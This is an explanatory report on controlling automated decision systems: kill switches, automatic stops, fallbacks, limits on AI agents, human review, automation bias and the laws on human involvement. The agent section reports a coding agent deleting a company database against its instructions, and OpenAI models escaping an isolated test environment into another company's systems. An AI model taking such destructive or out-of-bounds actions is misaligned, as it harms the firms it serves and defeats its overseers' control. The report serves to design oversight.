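The American market access rule, which Knight broke, applies to brokers that connect to an exchange. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems, and must send surveillance staff reports of completed trades immediately.

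These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can delegate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits. Every year, the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's certificate did not meet this requirement because, according to WilmerHale, it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

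The market access rule may soon change slightly. In June 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. The proposal would also amend the market access rule to match, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These amendments probably concern a sentence that exempts some orders sent to comply with Rule 611, so the limits themselves should remain. The wider changes could come in early 2027, according to *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026).

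The European Union's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. A firm must also count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Alerts about possible trouble must appear within five seconds, and both the trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to the trader must watch for them. Once a year, the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest volume of the past six months.

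RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. To cancel the right orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its published answers that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, and that a firm with one unified system could use a button. ESMA also asks for gradual procedures to limit the risk of disrupting the market.

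The kill function cancels orders, but it can't undo completed trades or stop a faulty algorithm from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and for managing the shares it has already bought. A payment company likewise has to cancel the payouts in the queue, stop the program that creates them and deal with the money that has already left.

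ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the regulator expects firms to apply these rules. It followed a review of firms' controls prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The review found that most firms had limits, but that their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn a trader at a lower threshold. It says that a firm that splits a large order into small ones must check the running total as well as each piece, in case the algorithm gets into a loop, as Knight's router did.

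RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. ESMA also suggests testing again after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

ESMA's advice to code hard blocks into the trading algorithm itself where possible is doubtful. A built-in block makes it harder for a trader to raise the limit, but it gives little protection against a fault in the algorithm. Knight's Power Peg lost its built-in limit through a later change to the program. A firm can put one limit inside the algorithm and an independent one outside it.

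European exchanges must also limit the number of orders each member sends per second, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* in the FCA Handbook. The same article, reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders. The example firm could ask its bank for a similar safeguard, such as a daily limit on transfers out of its account, which would still work if all of the firm's own software failed.

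### An automatic stop for the example firm

An automatic stop has to measure many decisions together. If a model declines too many ordinary payments, a limit on individual decisions can't detect the problem, because each decline looks reasonable by itself.

In five minutes, the example firm processes 15,000 payments and expects to decline 1% of them, or 150. The number varies by chance, and if declines are independent of one another, the standard deviation is

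√(15,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 12.2

Suppose the firm sets its limit at 211, five standard deviations above the average. When the count reaches 211, the gate switches from the model to the fallback.

The fault from the earlier examples, which declines 5% of good payments, adds 2.5 declines a second to the usual 0.5. If the firm restarts its count every five minutes and the fault begins at the start of a count, the total reaches 211 in about 70 seconds. By then the fault has caused about 175 wrong declines and cost about $880, compared with $7,500 when engineers need ten minutes to stop it.

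A sliding count, which always covers the last five minutes, reaches the limit sooner, in about 24 seconds. It already contains about 150 declines when the fault begins, so it needs only 61 more.

The same limit often misses small changes. If declines rise to 1.3%, a five-minute block contains 195 on average, and about seven blocks in eight stay under the limit of 211. Yet this rise adds 12,960 wrong declines a day. At $5 each, they cost $64,800, which cancels the firm's whole gain from deciding live.

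The firm could lower the limit or count over a longer period. The table uses fixed blocks and assumes that the 5% fault starts at the beginning of a block.

| Count | Limit | False stops from chance alone | Time to catch the 5% fault | Blocks that catch a rise to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 187 | One every two days | 62 seconds | 73% |
| Five minutes | 211 | One in seven years | 70 seconds | 13% |
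| One hour | 2,011 | Less than one a century | 11 minutes | Nearly all |

The five-minute limit of 211 catches large faults and the hourly limit catches small ones, so the two work well together. The firm could also use 187 as a soft block that alerts an engineer without stopping anything.

An automatic stop also needs a lower limit on the number of declined payments. If the model begins to approve everything, the sliding count of declines falls from its average of 150 to 89, a drop of five standard deviations, in about two minutes. Neither limit detects a model that declines the usual number of payments but picks the wrong ones.

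### The cost of a false stop

The figures for false stops are too optimistic, because real declines are not independent. An outage at a large bank, or thousands of unusual payments for a popular concert, can cause many declines at once. If the true standard deviation were 25 instead of 12, a limit of 211 would stop the model about twice a day. Before switching on the stop, the firm should test it on the counts from the past few months to see when it would have triggered.

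Thieves can also trigger the automatic stop. They often test stolen card numbers by making many small payments, which the model correctly declines. Only 61 extra declines in five minutes, or about one every five seconds, would take an average count to the limit. If the firm's fallback is to approve everything, the stop would let the thieves' payments through, and a thief who knew this could trigger it deliberately. To prevent this, the firm can count declines by merchant. If most of the extra declines come from a single merchant, it can block that merchant and leave the model running.

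Whether to accept more false stops depends on what they cost. If the example firm approves everything while the model is stopped, it loses the model's net gain of $64,800 a day, or $45 a minute. The 5% fault costs $750 a minute. If real and false stops last equally long, the stop is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 in 17 is real, so a fairly sensitive stop makes sense. But engineers who face a false stop every other night may start to restart the model without looking into the cause, which would remove the protection the stop is meant to provide.

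A sensible policy is to let many people stop the model but very few restart it. Nobody whose bonus depends on the day's sales should restart it. RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its own limits have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA would not let traders override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit thoroughly.

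While the fallback makes the decisions, the stopped model can keep scoring payments as a shadow test. If it would still decline 900 payments in five minutes, the fault is still there. If that number has fallen back to about 150, the engineers have good evidence that the fault has gone, but they also need to know what caused it. They can then return 1% of traffic to the model and increase the share as they would in a canary release. An automatic restart is riskier because an intermittent fault, such as Cloudflare's alternation of good and bad files, would keep switching the system between the model and the fallback.

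### Choosing a fallback

The choice of fallback depends on which error is worse. For the checkout, suppose the firm's previous model catches 40% of fraud and declines 1% of payments, while a simple rule using only the amount and the type of shop catches 20% of fraud and wrongly declines 0.3% of good payments.

| What decides | Fraud losses per hour | Wrong declines per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
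| Live model | $10,800 | $8,100 | $18,900 |
| Simple rule | $17,280 | $2,700 | $19,980 |
| Previous model (fail stale) | $12,960 | $8,280 | $21,240 |
| Approve everything (fail open) | $21,600 | $0 | $21,600 |
| Refuse everything (fail closed) | $0 | $898,200 | $898,200 |

The simple rule is the best fallback here, even though it catches half as much fraud as the previous model. Failing open is only slightly worse, and it costs less than failing closed until fraud exceeds 1 in 13 payments, about 38 times the usual rate. Fraud could reach that rate if the outage lasted for hours and fraudsters heard about it.

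The payout system should instead fail closed, because delaying a payout by a day does far less harm than sending the money to a thief. One company can therefore need opposite fallbacks for two decisions about the same merchant. It can also try several fallbacks in order, as Cloudflare's repaired proxy does.

The firm needs to use the fallback regularly to know whether it still works. The firm could let the simple rule decide a small share of payments every day, which would also keep estimates of the rule's error rates up to date.

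### Stand-in processing

Card networks have had a fallback for decades. When a shopper pays by card, the network asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. If the bank doesn't answer, perhaps because of maintenance or an outage, the network decides in its place. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* says this practice is as old as Visa's network. The network decides within milliseconds, using rules that each bank sets in advance.

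Those rules were often too strict. Visa's *Smarter STIP* explains that they treated all the accounts in one range of card numbers alike, regardless of each customer's history. Banks also tended to be cautious about decisions they would not be there to make. Visa approved 67% of payments when standing in, while the banks approved 93%. In February 2019, a Canadian processor was unavailable for eight hours and all 600,000 of its payments were declined. Visa counted 101 million payments a year during such outages. If that 26-point gap in approval rates applied to all of them, the rules turned away about 26 million payments a year that the banks would have approved.

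In October 2020, Visa began to offer a machine-learning model as an alternative. The model, trained on billions of past payments, predicts what each bank would decide and approves or declines payments accordingly when the bank is offline. During an outage at one European bank, the approval rate rose by more than 30% for payments without the card present and by 20% for those made in person.

Visa says the model matches the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a system that approved everything would match about 93%. Most of the banks' refusals happen because the customer has reached a limit or has too little money, not because of fraud, and an outside model can only estimate those limits and balances. Mastercard's own stand-in service handles this more directly by letting banks supply a spending limit for each account. Banks can also prepare separate settings for planned maintenance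 and for cyberattacks.

Stand-in processing works as a fallback because it runs on the network's computers, so a failure at the bank doesn't disable it. Replacing the rules with a model improved the decisions but made the system somewhat more complex. The network now needs limits and a fallback for the stand-in model too, and a bank's spending limits can provide part of that protection.

### When a simple controller can take over

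Control systems for machines can use a stricter form of fallback called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers can analyse completely, is the backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine can reach a state from which that controller could not bring it to safety.

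Take a warehouse vehicle that an AI system steers at 2 metres a second. If its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs

2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 0.2 metres first. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes when an obstacle is no less than 1.2 metres away. The vehicle will then stop in time whatever the AI system does, provided that the sensor, the monitor and the brakes work. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI system.

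This guarantee requires a safe state, a simple controller that can reach it, and a monitor that can detect how close the danger is. The checkout has no safe state, because approving a payment and refusing it can both do harm. Fraud reports also arrive too late for the monitor to detect the danger. Mistakes made under the firm's simple rule cost less, but the rule doesn't guarantee safety.

Payouts are much closer to the vehicle example, because holding the money is nearly safe and the firm knows exactly how much it has sent. The firm can also calculate a switching point. If five payouts of $40,000 can still leave after the gate triggers a stop, the gate has to trigger it once the firm has sent $200,000 to keep the total within $400,000.

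Many business decisions have a fallback that is only partly safe. A ride-hailing company can return to a fixed price list with a minimum and a maximum fare, which limits the error on each ride but may leave customers without drivers in a storm. A trading firm that stops its algorithm still owns the shares it has bought, and their price can fall. That is why RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down without disrupting the market. A firm should check that its fallback is safe and not just familiar, and rely more on cumulative limits where no safe state exists.

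### Limits for agents

A fraud model can only approve or decline, while an agent can take any action its software tools allow. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage and that PocketOS recovered the data two days later. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with login credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting the data, even though its instructions prohibited destructive actions without permission.

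A model can fail to follow a limit given as an instruction. A limit enforced outside the model would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided.

The first safeguard is to give each agent its own credentials, meaning the passwords or digital keys that allow access to a system. If an agent uses an engineer's key, it can do everything the engineer can, and the logs will not show which of them acted. A separate key also lets the firm cut off one agent without locking out its staff. The agent shouldn't be able to read any other keys, because it may use them if its own doesn't work.

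The firm should then keep the agent's permissions narrow. The complaints agent needs to read orders, send messages and issue refunds of up to $50. It doesn't need to delete records, change bank details or alter its own limits. The system that holds the records should enforce this, because an agent can find a way around a restriction that exists only in its tools. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models, while working on a test problem, used an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment and break into another company's systems. Few business agents will do anything so elaborate, but narrow permissions reduce the damage if one does, or if it makes an ordinary mistake.

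Some agents need to take irreversible actions, but a delay can restore the time for review. Suppose an agent that tidies up old records asks to delete a database. The storage system could hide the data at once and erase it only after seven days. If anyone needed the data, the firm would notice within minutes and could restore it just as quickly. The agent's key must not allow it to shorten the delay or erase the backups. The firm would pay for an extra week of storage, a small expense for most firms, although a legal duty to erase personal data may limit the delay.

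A week's delay doesn't suit customer emails, which the agent sends hundreds of times a day and can't recall. The firm can instead hold each email for a minute and limit how many the agent sends in an hour, so that a bad template reaches 50 customers rather than 5,000.

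## Deciding where human reviewers belong

Holding an email or a payout helps only if someone or something checks it in the meantime. People can notice problems that no rule covers, but they are slow and expensive, so a firm has to choose which decisions they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a person: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, watching the system and stepping in on exceptions; and over the loop, setting the system's goals and reviewing its overall results. A real-time decision system has nobody in the loop for most decisions, but the firm can still send a few cases to people instead of deciding them automatically, and have people check a sample of the rest afterwards.

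### How many cases people can review

The example firm declines 43,200 payments a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 2,160 hours a day, or 270 people working eight-hour shifts. Since the firm never closes, it would need about 380 employees to fill those shifts seven days a week. Reviewing only the least certain 2%, or 864 payments, would take 43 hours a day, which is work for five or six people.

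These are averages, and a fault can overwhelm the reviewers just when they are most needed. The firm normally sends them 36 cases an hour, enough work for two people. The fault that declines 5% of good payments would raise declines sixfold, to 10,800 an hour. If 2% of declines still went to review, two people would receive 216 cases an hour and have 33 seconds for each.

The firm should decide in advance what happens to a case that no reviewer reaches in time. It can keep a suspicious payout on hold, and it can let the model's decision on a card payment stand. Telling reviewers to work faster is worse than either option, because the records would show a human check that hardly took place.

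### Sending the least certain cases

In routing by confidence, the model decides the clear cases and people review the doubtful ones. For the example firm, the most doubtful payments are those with a chance of fraud near its break-even point of 1 in 13, not near 50%.

Suppose a shop can hold an order for a few hours so that a reviewer can approve or decline it. As before, a wrong approval costs $60 and a wrong decline $5. The model picks the option with the lower average cost, and that cost is the most a perfect reviewer could save. This maximum saving peaks at $4.62, when the chance of fraud is 1 in 13. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1.50. The table shows the maximum saving after subtracting the cost of the review.

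| Chance of fraud | Model's decision | Net gain, perfect reviewer | Net gain, reviewer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Approve | −$1.38 | −$2.40 |
| 5% | Approve | $1.50 | −$0.05 |
| 7.7% (1 in 13) | Either | $3.12 | $1.27 |
| 20% | Decline | $2.50 | −$0.70 |
| 50% | Decline | $1.00 | −$5.50 |

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time is worth paying only when the chance of fraud is between about 5% and 16%. Above that range, the reviewer approves too many frauds, which cost $60 each. A reviewer who also considered the model's score would do less harm in those cases, but would seldom change the decision.

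Routing by confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a count that ran ten minutes late, the thief's payment at 12:06 should have scored 11.3%, within the range worth reviewing. The model gave it 0.2%, so no reviewer would have seen it. A model trained on older kinds of fraud can also give new kinds a low score.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. It also cautions that the routing scores in its experiment were not validated as measures of confidence in the model's final answers. A firm that asks a language model how sure it is should compare the model's stated confidence with actual results before using it to route cases. If the model is wrong in 20% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, the firm needs a different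 signal.

Some cases should go to a person whatever the score. The example firm already requires approval for payouts above $100,000. It could also send reviewers any payout to a newly changed bank account, any case in which two models give conflicting results, and any decision that a customer disputes. Customers often have information that the model doesn't have, such as that a large purchase abroad was for a wedding.

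### Auditing a random sample

A random audit gives every decision a known chance of review, including those the model made with high confidence. The audit happens after the decision takes effect, so it can't prevent the first mistake, but it can uncover a kind of mistake that routing never sends to a reviewer.

Suppose the firm believes that its complaints agent gets about 2% of refunds wrong, and wants to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. The number of cases it needs is

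n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,000

Reviewing the 3,000 sampled cases at three minutes each takes 150 hours, or a week for four reviewers. A firm with a hundred times as many complaints would need a sample of about the same size.

Rare errors take many more audits to measure. About 0.1% of payments at the example firm are frauds that its model misses. To estimate that rate to within a quarter of its value, the firm would need to audit about 61,000 payments. Reviewers would still miss many of the frauds, because a purchase made with a stolen card can look just like one made by the card's owner. Audits work better for errors visible in the file, such as a refund for the wrong order.

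Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch 80% of wrong refunds but object to 1% of correct ones, a true error rate of 2% will look like 2.6%. The firm can estimate how often auditors make mistakes by having two of them review the same few hundred cases separately. It should also hide the agent's decision until each auditor has reached their own. The results can then go into the firm's monitoring data.

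### What reviewers miss

Hiding the decision matters because of automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of breast cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

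When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so a real product could have a different effect. Still, the radiologists were reading the kind of image they read at work, and even the most experienced got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

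The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The review also found that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

Effort also affects whether reviewers correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many review screens let reviewers agree with one click but require a written explanation to disagree. A firm can make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason in both cases or in neither.

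Some of this research may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but it was much weaker. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely on expertise alone, but a fraud analyst who has to answer for losses will probably be more careful than an online worker paid by the task.

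### Approving an agent's requests

Many firms have a person approve an agent's actions one at a time, and the best data on this practice comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

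Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

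An automatic check, which used a separate model to assess each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if the two had missed commands independently. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was in danger might look harder. But other figures in the same report suggest that real users also tire of being asked. 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an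 earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom.

Suppose someone at the example firm reviews 200 agent requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request would arrive about once a week, or about 20 times in 100 working days. At a 5% catch rate, the reviewer would stop about one of those 20 and approve the other 19.

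People pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do, so attention explains only part of the gap in rejection rates. Even so, a firm would do well to let its gate handle routine steps and have a person approve the plan and the few irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

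### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software checked whether Cigna covered the test or treatment on each claim for the diagnosis given. If not, it passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the report. That comes to about 100 hours of review. At three minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours.

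Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the check happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that doctors and patients could resubmit a claim or appeal. This answers the charge that patients went untreated, but some still received a bill, and it doesn't show that a doctor considered each claim. If the rule was simple enough to need no medical judgement, Cigna could have called the denials automatic and audited a sample, instead of having a doctor sign them, which made the process look like a review without improving it.

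A firm can detect this kind of review from its own logs. Reviewers who take two seconds over a file that takes a minute to read are probably not reviewing it. The same is probably true of reviewers who agree with the system 99.9% of the time, unless the system is nearly always right. To tell the difference, the firm should also plant known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, in cases that have no real effect. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

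### When review improves decisions

In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, and they identified most of the hallucinations. Assessments made with AMIE had fewer errors overall than those made by doctors alone, and evaluators preferred them. The trial did not test the model by itself, so we can't tell how much the doctors improved on it.

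Those conditions were favourable because the cardiologists had the training to judge each answer, could compare it with the patient's test results, and could question the model, which corrected its answer when they asked about a hallucination. Analysts at the example firm have a similar advantage when they phone a merchant about a changed bank account, because the call provides evidence the model didn't have.

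Courts offer a more mixed example. Some American judges receive a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendations 70% of the time and overrode the rest. One 2025 study found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. Extra information helped predict those judges' decisions but not those of the weaker judges, which suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. Other overrides may reflect racial bias. A firm should therefore track whether its reviewers' changes turn out to be right, and not treat a high override rate as a sign of good oversight.

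### What the law counts as human involvement

The law requires a human role in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

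One declined card payment is probably not significant enough, since the shopper can use another card, but freezing a self-employed merchant's income for two weeks might be. Only individuals have this right, so it does not cover a merchant that is a limited company.

Article 22 does not define how much human involvement stops a decision from being solely automated. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who signs 300 refusals in six minutes, Cigna's reported pace, could hardly meet those requirements.

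The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore does not avoid the rule if that person nearly always follows the score. If the example firm sold risk scores to lenders, it could be responsible under Article 22 for the lenders' refusals.

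The EU may soon amend the article. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU's data protection authorities replied that the prohibition in principle should stay. *Beyond Simplification*, from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that automated decisions could become the default in hiring and credit, and human intervention a formality.

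The national governments' compromise keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but accepts the Commission's reading of "necessary", according to the Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A May draft from the Council also keeps the right to human intervention. The governments agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February, as *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The present Article 22 remains in force until they agree and the new law applies.

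The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms can make most significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the old exceptions. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, a firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics). Ministers can further define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation. People must still be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, so a British firm needs reviewers even if they take no part in the original decision.

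The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter for companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so a company cannot use an automatic stop to dismiss a driver. Workers can also ask for a review of other significant decisions, and the company must reply with reasons within two weeks. The company must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee its systems and override them, and it can't punish those staff for doing so. The other laws largely lack this last protection, without which a reviewer may see a mistake and be afraid to say so.

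Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse those outputs, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the business using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

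These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act's credit-scoring category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the example firm's checkout model would probably fall outside it. The category would cover a model that decided whether to lend money to self-employed merchants.

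## Monitoring decisions whose outcomes arrive late

Reviewers see only a small share of a live system's decisions, and the example firm waits 30 to 90 days for fraud reports. By the time the first reports arrive, the model has made decisions on another 130 million payments. Until then, the firm has to judge the model by earlier, less informative signals.

A firm that runs the model overnight waits just as long to learn the outcome of most payments. But its analysts phone cardholders about suspicious payments every day and learn within hours how many were fraudulent. A firm that automates the decision loses these early labels unless it collects them another way.

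### Signals in the order they arrive

| Signal | Example at the payment firm | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Error messages, response times | Seconds | Wrong decisions delivered on time |
| Inputs | Missing values, age of the payment count | Seconds to minutes | Fraud that looks like ordinary shopping |
| Outputs | Share of payments declined, spread of scores | Minutes | The usual number of declines on the wrong payments |
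| Complaints and overrides | Calls from refused shoppers, payouts that analysts release | Hours to days | Errors that nobody notices or minds |
| Confirmed outcomes | Fraud reports | 30 to 90 days | Fraud among declined payments |

Service health, inputs and outputs are available for every payment, so they can trigger an automatic stop. A rise in complaints can reveal wrong declines the same day, because shoppers with genuine cards may call when a payment is refused. Complaints reveal little about missed fraud, since thieves won't report approved payments. The number of overrides depends on how many cases reviewers see, so the firm should track overrides per case reviewed.

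Partial evidence of fraud can arrive before the final reports. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Stripe looks for early signs that a fraud model is getting worse by monitoring disputes and the results of 3-D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank confirms the buyer's identity.

### The population stability index

Banks often measure drift in a model's inputs or scores with the population stability index, or PSI. The firm divides a feature into groups and compares each group's share of payments now (P) with its share when the firm built the model (q):

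PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

| Payment amount | Training data | Early November | Week before Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| $20 to $100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Over $100 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| PSI | | 0.09 | 0.32 |

In early November, the small payments contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022, the middle group contributes nothing, and the large payments contribute (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.069. The total is about 0.09.

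By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, warn that these limits do not account for how many records or groups a firm compares. The index also becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two periods. In the table, the share of large payments has doubled by early November, yet this would count as no substantial change under the rule.

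Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because with large samples they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from the same review, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test finds the change significant, although it would matter to hardly any bank. The example firm handles 100,000 payments every 33 minutes, so it could get alarms like this all day. It would do better to calculate the PSI between pairs of ordinary past weeks and investigate only values well above those.

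### Drift without harm and harm without drift

The firm receives more large payments at Christmas, which gives a PSI of 0.32, but the model's probabilities are still correct if payments with a given score are as likely to be fraudulent as before.

Suppose thieves find a way past the model, and the fraud it misses doubles from 4,320 to 8,640 payments a day. This would cost another $259,200 a day, as much as all the fraud the model stops. But fraud is so rare that the inputs would not visibly change. Even if every extra fraudulent payment were between $20 and $100, that group's share of payments would rise only from 40% to 40.1%, and the PSI would be less than 0.00001.

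*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of drift signals on about 590,000 online transactions, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the one that affected only the link between the inputs and fraud.

A better drift statistic would not fix this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit: without an assumption connecting the old data to the new, more unlabelled inputs cannot reveal how the labels have changed. Drift statistics are good at finding broken data and unfamiliar customers, but a drift chart that shows no change is poor evidence that a fraud model still works.

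### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The automatic stop described earlier counts declines over a fixed period. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total of the evidence that a rate has changed, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the rule in this form:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀))

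Here p₀ is the probability of the latest result at the normal rate, and p₁ is its probability at the higher rate the firm wants to detect. Suppose the normal decline rate is 1% and the higher rate is 1.5%. Each decline adds ln(0.015 ÷ 0.01) = 0.405 to the total, and each approval changes it by ln(0.985 ÷ 0.99) = −0.005. At the normal rate, approvals lower the total more than declines raise it on average, so it keeps returning to zero. It can't go below zero, so a month with few declines can't hide a later fault.

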